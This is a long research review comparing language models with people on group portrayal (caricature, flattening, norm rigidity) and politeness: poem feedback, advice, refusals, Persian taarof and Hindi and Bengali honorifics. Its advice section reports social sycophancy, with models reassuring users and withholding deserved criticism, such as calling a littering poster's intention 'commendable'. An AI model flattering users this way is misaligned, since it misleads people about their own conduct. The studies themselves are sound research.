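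The problem is more serious for the study's finding that models also overstate the importance of country. The study has about 91 respondents per question in the international survey. If they come from all 63 countries, each country has fewer than two respondents on average, and country would explain about 69% of the variation by chance even if the model ignored nationality. This result would need a larger sample to count as evidence against the compression that Eriksson and colleagues found.

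Models don't always exaggerate American groups either. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) replaced the entire demographic identity in a prompt and compared the model's answers with Pew opinion surveys. The answers moved by less than 2% of their error, so answers that were wrong by 20 percentage points would have moved by less than 0.4 points. These small shifts did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of the named group. Attributes based on race had the weakest and least stable effects.

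### Personas that write about themselves

In free text, a model can exaggerate a group by changing the topic, as when GPT-4, simulating a nonbinary persona, turned from computers to identity. Cheng and colleagues measured how often this happened across 15 personas and 30 topics. Each topic had a general version, such as "cars", and a specific one, such as "overcoming fear of driving".

When GPT-4 wrote online forum posts as different personas, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. In interviews, the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five. The personas of men and women had low scores. The Asian personas also had low scores, which surprised the researchers.

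Caricature also varied by topic and was strongest on broad, uncontroversial ones such as health, relationships and education. The researchers wrote five versions of the health topic, and the scores fell as the versions became more specific. One likely reason is that "health" gives the model little to write about, so the persona is the most specific thing in the prompt, whereas a question about a particular problem gives it other material. Researchers who want to know how a community handles refusals should therefore describe a particular refusal instead of asking for "thoughts on refusing".

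GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores show how a leading model behaved in 2023. More recent tests of exaggeration have mostly scored survey answers, which can't show whether a text about computers turns into one about identity. The experiment would be easy to repeat on current models.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) adds the human comparison that CoMPosT lacks. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered from the perspective of each group. The researchers could then check whether a model's answers as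 a Black woman, for instance, resembled Black women's own answers or other people's imitations of them.

The researchers made 24 comparisons per identity on the question of what it is like to belong to the group, using six measures of similarity for each of the four models. The models' answers as a White person were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of the comparisons, as a person with impaired vision in 18, and as a nonbinary person in 16. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person imitating someone with impaired vision may think first of that person's eyesight rather than their opinions on immigration.

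Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because people seldom state their identity when they write, so phrases such as "a White person" often come from someone other than the person described. Consistent with this, when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man", the models' answers were generally closer to those of Black participants. Names helped less for White men and women. On more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, the models' answers did not lean towards outsiders' imitations of a group. The problem seems to be greatest when a question leaves room for performing an identity.

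### A hundred answers and few opinions

The same experiment is among the best-known evidence of flattening. The models' answers varied less than people's on every question and on nearly every measure of diversity. When the researchers sorted 100 answers to a question into five categories, answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Asked what it is like to be nonbinary, the models often described how hard it is when people ignore your pronouns. Real participants gave more varied accounts, and one mentioned using both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and three of the four measures of diversity were still below the human level.

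Part of this result follows from the design, since the model answered the same short prompt 100 times while the human answers came from 100 different people. One remedy is to give the model information about each person it simulates. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) asked 300 people what they saw in inkblots and abstract paintings, then gave GPT-4o mini a participant's responses to three images and had it predict the same person's response to a fourth. The predictions were more varied than when the model was given only a group label, but still much more alike than people's responses. Adding more description may even make the simulated people more alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that more elaborate personas became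 less distinct from one another in both the models' internal representations and their behaviour.

Models may also portray some groups as more uniform than others. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words, such as stories and biographies, about American men and women of four ethnic groups. They measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Between women and men, it was only 0.04. Two of the stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice, he" and continued with almost the same sentence.

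The study included no texts by human writers, so it shows that GPT-3.5 treated the groups differently but not how much its texts differed from what people would write. Psychological research has found that people also see less powerful groups as more uniform, so human writers given the same assignment might have produced a similar difference.

### Treating an optional norm as binding

A model can also describe a norm correctly but exaggerate how strictly people hold to it. Suppose guests at a dinner in India normally wait for the host before eating, and one guest would rather start while the food is hot. Some people would consider waiting essential, while others wouldn't mind if the guest started. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces PACT, a large collection of such scenes in which a model must choose between following the local norm and allowing the personal preference.

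The models differed widely in how often they chose the norm over personal preference. Mistral-7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. Qwen-3-4B and DeepSeek-7B also favoured norms, OLMo-2-7B was in between, and Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed preferences most often. The country in the scene affected the choice much more than the characters' age or gender. Models were more permissive in Western and Latin American settings, and stricter in most of Asia and the Middle East. This pattern could reflect real differences in how strictly people apply norms, or a stereotype about those people. The human part of the study covers too few countries to tell which.

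For that part, 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States made 4,098 judgments about 63 scenes. They said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed least about scenes set in their own country. This fits a common finding in psychology that people see more variety in their own group than in others, so a norm may seem firmer to outsiders than to people in the country.

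On these two questions, Qwen, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama chose the norm more often than people did, while OLMo chose personal preferences far more often than people did. Mistral and DeepSeek were closest to people overall. The larger collection of scenes suggested almost the reverse, with GPT-5.4-mini and Llama looking permissive and Mistral rigid. A model can be more permissive than other models and still be stricter than people, and changing the question can change which model looks strict.

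The models were also poor at identifying which scenes people disagree about. Borah and colleagues measured how much each model's answers varied when it took on different personas, and compared this with the disagreement among participants. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Each scene had only about 65 human judgments, split between two questions, so some of the apparent disagreement is noise and the true correlation is probably higher. Still, a model can pick the majority's answer and miss that a large minority disagrees. A user who asks it about the dinner may be told that guests must wait, when many people in India would say it depends on the host.

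The scenes allow only two answers, which makes the norms look more rigid than they are. A real guest could ask the host whether to start. GPT-4o also wrote the competing preferences. Reviewers found them plausible, but nobody collected them from people in those situations.

### Why parties but not societies?

Models put Republicans and Democrats too far apart but not Brazil and Japan, so they don't simply exaggerate whatever distinguishes a group. The party study used older models, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. GPT-4 pushed the parties apart in Jeoung and colleagues' study, yet in 2023 it also put Americans and South Koreans too close together on four of five personality traits, measured in points. Researchers found exaggerated partisans again in 2026. Nobody seems to have put the original party questions and the everyday norms to the same set of current models,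 which would settle the matter.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the question's wording more directly. They asked some people what they saw in the inkblots and paintings, and asked others to predict what members of two opposed groups would see. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 did both tasks, first with a persona prompt such as "You are a Republican" and then as predictors. The researchers had a classifier guess the group from each set of responses, so an accuracy of 50% means it could not tell the two groups apart.

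| Republicans and Democrats | Answering as a member | Predicting the group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 64% | 79% |

Real Republicans and Democrats hardly differed in what they saw, and GPT-4o mini correctly showed almost no difference between them with the persona prompt. When it predicted their responses instead, its predictions showed a large difference. People also predicted a difference that was too large, but to a lesser degree. Because there was almost no real difference to enlarge, the model's predictions are closer to a false portrayal than to a caricature.

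However, the two tasks differed in more than one way. The prediction task named both groups and falsely stated that research had found differences between them. The classifier in the table was also GPT-4o mini, which may recognise its own stereotypes more easily than people's. When Llama was the classifier, it still identified the party from GPT-4o mini's predictions 84% of the time, compared with 57% for people's predictions.

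Wording can also change how a model treats countries. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States and had it write down the social norms in them. People from those countries rated its norms as about as accurate as those written by their compatriots, but less specific to the culture and less stereotypical. The researchers then asked the model to rate norms as a person from each country. Chinese participants moderately agreed that "It is bad to work all of the time", but GPT-4o, answering as a Chinese person, most often disagreed. Answering as an Iranian, it strongly agreed that young bachelors are discouraged from living alone, while Iranian participants were divided.

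So the same model wrote bland norms and gave stereotyped ratings. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose norms that participants considered stereotypical, so the ratings are not typical of all norms. The participants also lived in English-speaking countries, so their views may differ from those of people in China or Iran. Wording can't fully explain when models exaggerate. In the inkblot study, predicting a group's responses led to exaggeration, but Eriksson and colleagues also asked for predictions and found compression.

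Another difference is that a party like the Republicans has an obvious rival, while a country like Brazil doesn't. If exaggeration depends on the comparison group, as Bordalo and colleagues argue, comparing a group with one fixed rival should produce more of it than comparing it with 89 other societies. The inkblot study named both groups together, but it also changed other things, so it didn't isolate the effect. GPT-4o's stereotyped Iranian shows that a prompt can produce exaggeration without naming a rival. A simple experiment would be to ask about Brazil alone, then about Brazil and Japan in the same prompt, and see whether the gap grows.

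The remaining possible explanation is how much text discusses the difference between the groups. Newspapers constantly describe how the parties differ on abortion, while national differences in everyday norms get much less attention. Models would then compress a difference when they have little information about it, which fits their low pattern accuracy for everyday norms. This explanation also fits the stereotyped ratings for China, where overwork is a familiar topic. But more information should bring the gap closer to its real size, not triple it. To explain exaggeration, the text about parties must also be slanted, perhaps because it concerns politicians and activists more than ordinary voters, or because partisans write it about each other. Partisans do tend to overestimate the other side's willingness to subvert democracy, according to research described in *Deep Binding of Language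 Model Virtual Personas* (2025).

This seems the most promising explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of these studies measured how much text the models had seen about each contrast, or how slanted that text was. Researchers could test the explanation without access to the training data by asking a model identically worded questions about pairs of countries with a famous contrast, such as punctual Germans and relaxed Brazilians, and pairs that people rarely compare. If the explanation is right, the model should exaggerate the famous differences and understate the others, even when the real differences are equally large.

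## Are models polite in the way English speakers are?

The studies so far mostly named a group and asked a model to describe it or speak for it. Even when a prompt names no group, the model's answer is blunt or polite to some degree. Assistants have a reputation for being too polite. Testing that reputation requires knowing how English speakers behave in the same situation. Psychologists have closely studied how they tell somebody what they thought of that person's poem.

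### "It wasn't terrible"

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) gave 202 people in the United States short scenes in which, for example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Each scene showed Ann's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and whether she wanted to give accurate feedback, make Bob feel good, or both. Participants built her reply from "It was" or "It wasn't" followed by "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", which made eight possible replies.

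When the poem was bad and Ann wanted to be both honest and kind, people chose "It wasn't" more often than when she had only one of these aims. This is an odd choice, since "It wasn't terrible" misdescribes a poem worth zero hearts and doesn't flatter Bob much either. Yoon and colleagues explain it with a formula for the value of saying $w$ when the true rating is $s$:

$$U(w; s) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(w; s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(w) + \omega_{\text{pres}}\,U_{\text{pres}}(w) - C(w)$$

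- $U_{\text{inf}}$ rewards honesty. It is the logarithm of the probability that Bob, on hearing $w$, gives to the true rating.
- $U_{\text{soc}}$ rewards kindness. It is the number of hearts Bob will think he got, on average.
- $U_{\text{pres}}$ rewards Ann for how she comes across. It is high when Bob is likely to infer the mix of honesty and kindness that she wants to project.
- $C$ is the cost of using more words, and each $\omega$ (omega) is the weight Ann gives to an aim.

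Speakers choose a phrase more often the higher its value. "It wasn't terrible" does only moderately well on honesty and kindness, but it makes Ann look as if she cares about both. A speaker who cared only about honesty would have said "terrible", and one who cared only about kindness would have said "amazing". The formula still explained 92% of the variation in people's choices without the term for how Ann comes across, compared with 97% with it. But only the full formula predicted the preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when Ann had both aims and the performance was worth nothing. That term also had the largest estimated weight under all three sets of instructions, even when Ann only wanted to inform.

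In this experiment, Americans softened their language most when honesty and kindness conflicted. A model that was equally gentle in every situation would be polite without following their norm.

### The same menus for language models

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) gave the task to 11 models and collected 30 answers to each scene. The table shows some of the correlations between how often people and models chose each phrase. Rank correlations compare only the phrases' order of popularity, while ordinary correlations also depend on each phrase's share of the choices.

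| | All goals, rank | Kind, ordinary | Informative, ordinary | Kind, rank | Informative, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
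| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Larger models generally did better, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than several open models. The best open model, Llama 3.3, also reproduced the main human result. It preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad" when a speaker with both aims thought a performance was worth nothing.

The models' answers varied less than people's. In many scenes people divided their choices among several phrases, while a model usually chose the same one each time. Giving the speaker an ethnicity, a city and an occupation made little difference. This looks like the flattening that other studies found, though here too the human variety comes from many different people.

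Zhao and Hawkins also report that models sometimes kept softening when the speaker only wanted to inform. People with that goal often chose "was bad" for a poor performance. The correlations give mixed support for the report of unwanted softening. For the two large Llama models, the ordinary correlation is lower for the informative goal than for the kind one, but the rank correlation is higher. GPT-4o does slightly better on the informative goal by both measures. A low ordinary correlation can also come from a model being harsher than people, for example if it always said "terrible" where people were split between "terrible" and "bad". It seems safest to treat the unwanted softening as a habit of some models.

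When the scene gave the speaker no goal, most models' choices resembled the ones they made when trying to be both honest and kind. GPT-4o was an exception. Its default choices had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ones it made when trying to be informative. This result also depends on the measure. Llama 3.3's default choices were closest to its "both" choices by rank correlation, but to its informative ones by ordinary correlation, so we can learn little from the menus about how kind models are by default.

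### Praise with a hedge in it

Because people don't normally choose what to say from a list of eight phrases, Zhao and Hawkins had 156 people in the United States and Britain write four replies each in their own words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 each replied once to all 208 scenes and were told to keep their replies as short as possible. This produced 624 replies from people and 624 from models.

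Of these 1,248 replies, 527 used a simple formula such as "It was good", and only 35 of the 527 contained a negation. When people and models wrote their own replies, they seldom used "wasn't terrible", although the menus had made it look like the standard polite answer in English. Instead, they praised the effort, mentioned potential or suggested a change.

To compare these methods, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the polite expressions in every reply, then checked and corrected the labels. The final list has 39 strategies: 16 forms of positive politeness, 8 of negative politeness, 10 kinds of hint and 5 kinds of blunt statement. People and models both relied mainly on positive and negative politeness, and both used more positive politeness for better performances. But when they had something nice to say, people cut back on hedging and indirectness more than models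 did.

In one pair of replies, the speaker wants to be informative about a poem worth two hearts out of three. A person wrote, "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good." A model wrote that it liked most of the poem but "there's definitely room for improvement in a few places". The model's reply is more guarded, but it also mentions that the poem has faults, which the person's reply does not. Some of the extra negative politeness may come from this, because a model that mentions more faults has more to soften. Counting hedges can't distinguish a more cautious speaker from a more critical one.

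The overall difference is also small. Zhao and Hawkins measure it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes of strategies are identical and increases the more they differ.

| Mixes of strategies compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Replies to zero-heart and three-heart performances | 0.286 |
| Informative and kind replies | 0.180 |
| GPT-4.1's labels and the corrected labels | 0.073 |
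| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's labels and the corrected labels | 0.026 |
| People's and models' replies | 0.023 |

The quality of the poem changed the mix of strategies about twelve times as much as whether a person or a model wrote the reply. The choice of labeller mattered at least as much as the kind of writer. These comparisons don't overturn the finding, because the same people corrected the labels for both kinds of reply, and a difference confined to good performances would look small in an average over all of them. But they do mean that the models used much the same strategies as people and were a little too cautious when giving praise.

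That small excess of hedging could still mislead users. People usually have a reason to hedge, so listeners look for the criticism behind hedged praise. If a model adds hedges by default, users may read doubt into its praise.

The models also exaggerated the differences between goals. The researchers trained a classifier to guess which of the four goals, such as being kind, a reply was written for. It was right about 40% of the time for people's replies and 70% for models' replies, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of this gap may reflect a lack of variety, since only three models wrote all the model replies.

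### Preferred is not the same as typical

Another 156 people compared the replies without writing any themselves. They preferred the model's reply to the person's in 66% of comparisons. This share was highest when the speaker wanted to be informative, at 72%, and lowest when the scene gave no goal, at 58%.

Winning such a comparison doesn't show that a model has mastered English politeness, because a reply can win by being unlike what people usually write. Suppose nine people in ten say "Yeah, it was good" and one in ten writes a warm, specific sentence about the second verse. Most judges might prefer the specific sentence. A model that always wrote one would win nearly every comparison, but it would give a foreigner learning English the wrong idea of how friends talk about poems.

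This is the familiar gap between what people do and what they approve of. English speakers may approve of more tactful feedback than they give. If so, the models are closer to what speakers approve of than to what they do. But the contest is weak evidence even of what speakers approve of. The human writers were paid participants typing replies for imaginary friends, and they may have taken less trouble than they would with a real one. The judges were also bystanders choosing between two sentences on a screen, and someone who has just read out a poem may react differently to carefully cushioned criticism.

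The judges' choices also gave no evidence that they like hedging. The preferred and rejected replies used statistically indistinguishable mixes of strategies. A classifier that could tell people's replies from models' 83% of the time could pick the preferred reply only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, so these measures did not capture what the judges preferred.

### Much gentler with advice

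The difference is far larger when people ask for personal advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people on 3,027 questions about topics such as relationships, exhaustion and loneliness. It defines social sycophancy as overprotecting the user's face, or public self-image. Its test, ELEPHANT, uses GPT-4o to check each reply for several habits.

| Share of replies that… | People | Models |
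|---|---|---|
| reassure the user or express empathy | 22% | 76% |
| use indirect language | 20% | 87% |
| suggest only coping or reflection, without changing the situation | 17% | 53% |
| accept the way the user framed the problem | 60% | 90% |

One user described a boyfriend who lied and stole medication. A person answered, "End it." GPT-4o's response expressed sympathy and listed steps the user "might consider taking", beginning with open communication.

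*FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test of sycophancy, objects that ELEPHANT counts any acknowledgement of feelings against a model, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. This is a good objection to calling 76% of replies sycophantic. It matters less here, because we can compare politeness by counting warm and indirect replies, whether or not the warmth is harmful.

The human baseline is a bigger problem. The human replies come from earlier studies of advice, and the printed examples read like comments from strangers on a forum. A friend talking in person would probably offer reassurance more than 22% of the time. Length may also inflate the gap, because each label is a yes or a no and a long reply has more room for at least one hedge. Humans and models both kept their feedback on poems short, which may be one reason they differed so much less there.

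Another result from the study is harder to explain by tone or length. Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts whose top comment said yes. On average, the models did not find fault with the poster in 42% of them. One poster had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The models omitted disagreement as well as softening it. However, the verdicts came from one rather outspoken community, and other English speakers might be more forgiving.

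Models can also be more forward than people. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026), people and models judged when a facilitator should step into an online discussion. The models favored intervening more readily than people did and treated neutral exchanges as occasions for encouragement. They showed too much positive politeness and too little negative politeness, which includes leaving people alone, whereas the poem experiment found the reverse.

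### Refusals without an apology

Models hardly soften their refusals of harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 such requests to 16 models from six developers. The models declined 77% of the time, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 to classify how the models declined.

In about 90% of the refusals, the model said outright that it would not do what the user wanted, and none contained a hedge. Only 3% had an explanatory preface of the kind people use to delay a "no" ("It's a lovely idea, but that week is very busy for me, so…"). That figure is approximate because GPT-5.5 and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, disagreed on which refusals had one, but human coders also found very few. In 70% of refusals the model gave an ethical reason, implying that the user was wrong to ask. To soften the refusal, models offered other help in 55% of cases and provided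 some in 39%.

Among OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the share of refusals that included an apology or expression of regret fell from over 90% for those released in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% by early 2026. The poem and advice studies tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results may no longer hold for newer models either.

Li and colleagues contrast this style with human refusals, which often include apologies, hedges and explanations. But they collected no human replies to the same requests, relying instead on earlier research on how people refuse. The situations in that research are too different for it to serve as a baseline. Someone who declines a dinner invitation is disappointing a host who has done nothing wrong and whom they hope to see again. One of the 200 requests was about where to stab a person to paralyse them, and the apologies and excuses that are polite when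 declining an invitation would be inappropriate there.

The study therefore shows that models refuse bluntly, but not that they are blunter than people would be. To compare them, researchers could have people answer the same 200 requests, or have models turn down invitations and favours.

The finding about self-harm is more worrying because Li and colleagues compare the models' refusals with British clinical guidance, which calls for a non-judgmental attitude, rather than with dinner invitations. The models showed the most sympathy in these cases, but about 40% of their refusals still described the request or the act as wrong.

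### Requests and everyday disagreement

In a request, unlike a refusal, advice or feedback, the speaker is the one asking for something, and there is plenty of evidence on how English speakers make requests. *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013) introduced the Stanford Politeness Corpus, which contains requests from Wikipedia and the question site Stack Exchange that people rated for politeness. Small changes of wording affect the ratings a good deal. "Could you please…" is polite, while "You need to…" is impolite. Hedges such as "Would you by any chance…" raise the rating, and plain statements of fact lower it.

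Zhao and Hawkins borrowed some of these markers for their labels, but their scenes contain no requests. Researchers could use the corpus to test requests directly by telling a model what a Wikipedia editor wanted from a colleague, having it write the request, and comparing its wording and politeness rating with the editor's. How models make requests matters more as they act as agents and write to people on their users' behalf. An assistant that apologizes three times when asking someone for a trivial correction would embarrass its user, while a wordy answer to the user would not.

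Disagreement is harder to judge because English speakers disagree so differently in different settings. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites research showing that speakers in various cultures avoid open contradiction, and that people even help robots save face. Yet open contradiction is common in replies to political posts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. Before any special optimisation, a classifier could distinguish the models' replies from people's at least 85% of the time.

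A toxicity score was among the most useful clues for telling nearly every model from people on all three platforms, and words of affection and positive emotion also helped. The ranking of clues doesn't show whether models scored higher or lower than people on each one, and toxicity is not simply the opposite of politeness. Still, the models evidently failed to match the emotional tone of these communities. Post-trained models were generally easier to detect than those without post-training.

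It is therefore fair to call models too polite when they give advice, at least compared with strangers online, but a mild exaggeration when they give praise. The description doesn't fit their refusals. GPT-4o's advice, for example, was more reassuring and more indirect than people's, but 92% of its refusals gave no reason.

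## Do models follow politeness rules that English lacks?

English speakers can soften praise or a request in many ways, and few listeners would notice if a speaker left out one hedge. Some other languages have politeness rules that a speaker can clearly break. Persian taarof calls for particular moves in a particular order, and speakers of Hindi, Korean or Japanese have to choose a level of respect in almost every sentence. Researchers can therefore check whether a model followed these rules, as well as how much softening it used.

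### Refusing the chocolate, then taking it

Under the Iranian politeness rules called taarof, a guest normally declines an offer at first, and the host treats the first refusal as good manners and offers again. Gohari Sadr and colleagues describe a house party in Iran where a guest who is full has declined chocolate a couple of times. The host then says, "I won't take no for an answer. Just try one piece." The guest was right to decline earlier, but should now accept out of respect, even without intending to eat the chocolate. When the researchers gave this scene to people from outside Iran, one replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

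The scene comes from TaarofBench, a collection of 450 scenes based on 30 kinds of taarof described in academic and cultural sources. GPT-4 wrote variations on the original scenes, and five native speakers reviewed them all. Each scene gives a place, two roles and a remark, and the model has to reply as the other person. GPT-4 then decides whether the reply meets a written expectation. Its decisions matched human ones in 94% of the 50 cases the researchers checked.

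About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian. They also gave 33 people 30 scenes each: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language, and 11 non-Iranians.

| Replies that met the expectation | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes where taarof is out of place |
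|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The right-hand column tests for caricature, with scenes like the employee's special tea, which the chief executive should accept. A model that always had Iranians refuse would do very well in the left-hand column and fail in this one. The models tested missed more than half of the occasions for taarof but went wrong in at most 24% of the scenes without one, so they mostly erred as foreigners would, by leaving taarof out rather than overusing it.

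A model needs high scores in both columns to show that it knows when taarof applies. Someone who has never heard of the ritual will drink the tea, which is why the non-Iranians also did well in the right-hand column. Prompts in Persian raised the models' scores in the left-hand column considerably. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better even in English.

TaarofBench can detect misplaced taarof, but not excessive taarof where some is appropriate. GPT-4 only marks whether a reply meets the expectation, yes or no, so a taxi passenger who uses oaths and blessings to insist on paying would pass.

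According to the 2026 paper, one set of rituals is too narrow a basis for judging how well a model fits a culture. That is fair if the score is meant to measure knowledge of Iran as a whole. But the narrowness helps in distinguishing a norm from a caricature, because the sources specify the correct behavior in each scene.

The stereotypes appear in the reasons the models gave. Gohari Sadr and colleagues wrote 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in gender. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of scenes when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when it was a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar gap. Some research suggests that Iranians do use more taarof with women. But when a female colleague offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, saying that sharing food was inappropriate, "especially given our genders". Declining at first is correct whoever makes the offer, but the reason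 misrepresents Iranian offices. A test that checks only for the refusal can count this reply as a success. Some of the non-Iranian participants also reasoned from gender, for example that men should carry the heavier bags.

### Polite replies that break the rule

Developers often use software to rate how polite a text is. Gohari Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. In one scene, a man can't reach the top shelf in a grocery shop, and a woman remarks that the good things are always high up. Llama 3, playing the man, laughed, agreed and asked her to get the saffron down for him. The classifier rated this polite, but by Persian norms he should have hesitated before asking for help so directly.

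Many English speakers would find the reply charming, so the classifier has not really malfunctioned. But its score is not evidence that a model is polite in Persian.

Missing context can also mislead a model that judges politeness. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested such a judge on 135 of the replies about poems and other performances that Zhao and Hawkins collected. The judge recognised all 31 blunt statements but only 1 of 14 hints. It was given only the words, while the people who labelled the replies also knew the speaker's private rating, so they could tell that "It was interesting" was a veiled criticism when that rating was zero. A benchmark that relies on a judge like this would undercount indirect criticism, and this error matters most in communities where people criticise indirectly.

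### Does training on taarof make a model overdo it?

Gohari Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3 the ritual. The simplest method was to put 12 examples in the prompt. They also retrained the model in two ways: supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to produce good replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour a good reply over a bad one to the same scene. They kept 105 scenes out of training for a final test.

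| Llama 3 on the test scenes | Call for taarof | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

With DPO, the model came close to the native speakers' 81.8%. Both methods also raised accuracy in the last column, where a model that had merely learned to refuse more often would have done worse. The percentages imply that this column covers only 27 scenes, so DPO's gain amounts to two extra correct replies. In the training scenes, reported in the appendix, accuracy where taarof is out of place slipped from 86.6% to 85.7% with DPO, a difference of about one scene, and rose to 98.2% with supervised fine-tuning. There is no sign that the training reduced accuracy where taarof is out of place, though a small reduction could have gone unnoticed.

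The wording of the new replies gives more reason for doubt. In one scene, a friend offers to buy the popcorn at a cinema. After DPO, the model insisted on paying because "You're a guest in our home". The researchers list this as a success because the model insisted, but the friends weren't in anyone's home. The model seems to have learned a stock phrase along with the rule. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and graded the test, so part of the improvement may reflect GPT-4's version of taarof. Asking Iranians to compare the retrained model's replies with their own would show whether it had learned the ritual or an imitation of it.

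### Who gets respect in Hindi and Bengali

A Persian speaker can leave out taarof and still speak correctly, but in Hindi the pronoun and verb in "She is a doctor" must be either honorific (*ve chikitsak hain*) or plain (*vaha chikitsak hai*). In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label these forms in about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each of Hindi and Bengali. Honorifics appeared in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones.

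Editors of Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia tend to withhold honorifics from infamous people, children and foreigners. Lord Lytton, who was British, gets plain forms in both languages. Hindi editors also withhold honorifics more often from women than from men. Based on the study's ratios, about 82% of men and 68% of women get honorifics in Hindi, compared with 88% of men and 85% of women in Bengali. Malala Yousafzai, for example, gets honorific forms in Bengali but plain ones in Hindi.

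The researchers then had six models write about people with given characteristics. In one task, the models wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali, and in another they wrote in English and then translated their own text. The table shows how often the models used honorifics when the prompt included the person's name.

| | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, translated | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, translated |
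|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 56% | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 38% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93% | 64% | 99% | 63% |
| Krutrim-2 (Indian) | 71% | 35% | 97% | 53% |
| Gemma 7B | 73% | 50% | 27% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 29% | 76% | 35% |

Every figure for translated text is below Wikipedia's. English has no honorific verb forms, so the verbs in an English draft don't show how much respect the writer intends, and the models often failed to add the honorific forms when translating. A model's translation can therefore be rude even when the user's English draft was not.

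When they wrote directly in Bengali, three of the models used honorifics for nearly everybody, compared with a measured share of 86.6% on Bengali Wikipedia. This looks like an exaggeration of Bengali courtesy, though a smaller one than the figures suggest, because GPT-4o probably undercounted the honorifics on Wikipedia. In a check against native speakers on 100 Bengali articles, it missed about 15% of those with honorifics and hardly ever found honorifics that weren't there.

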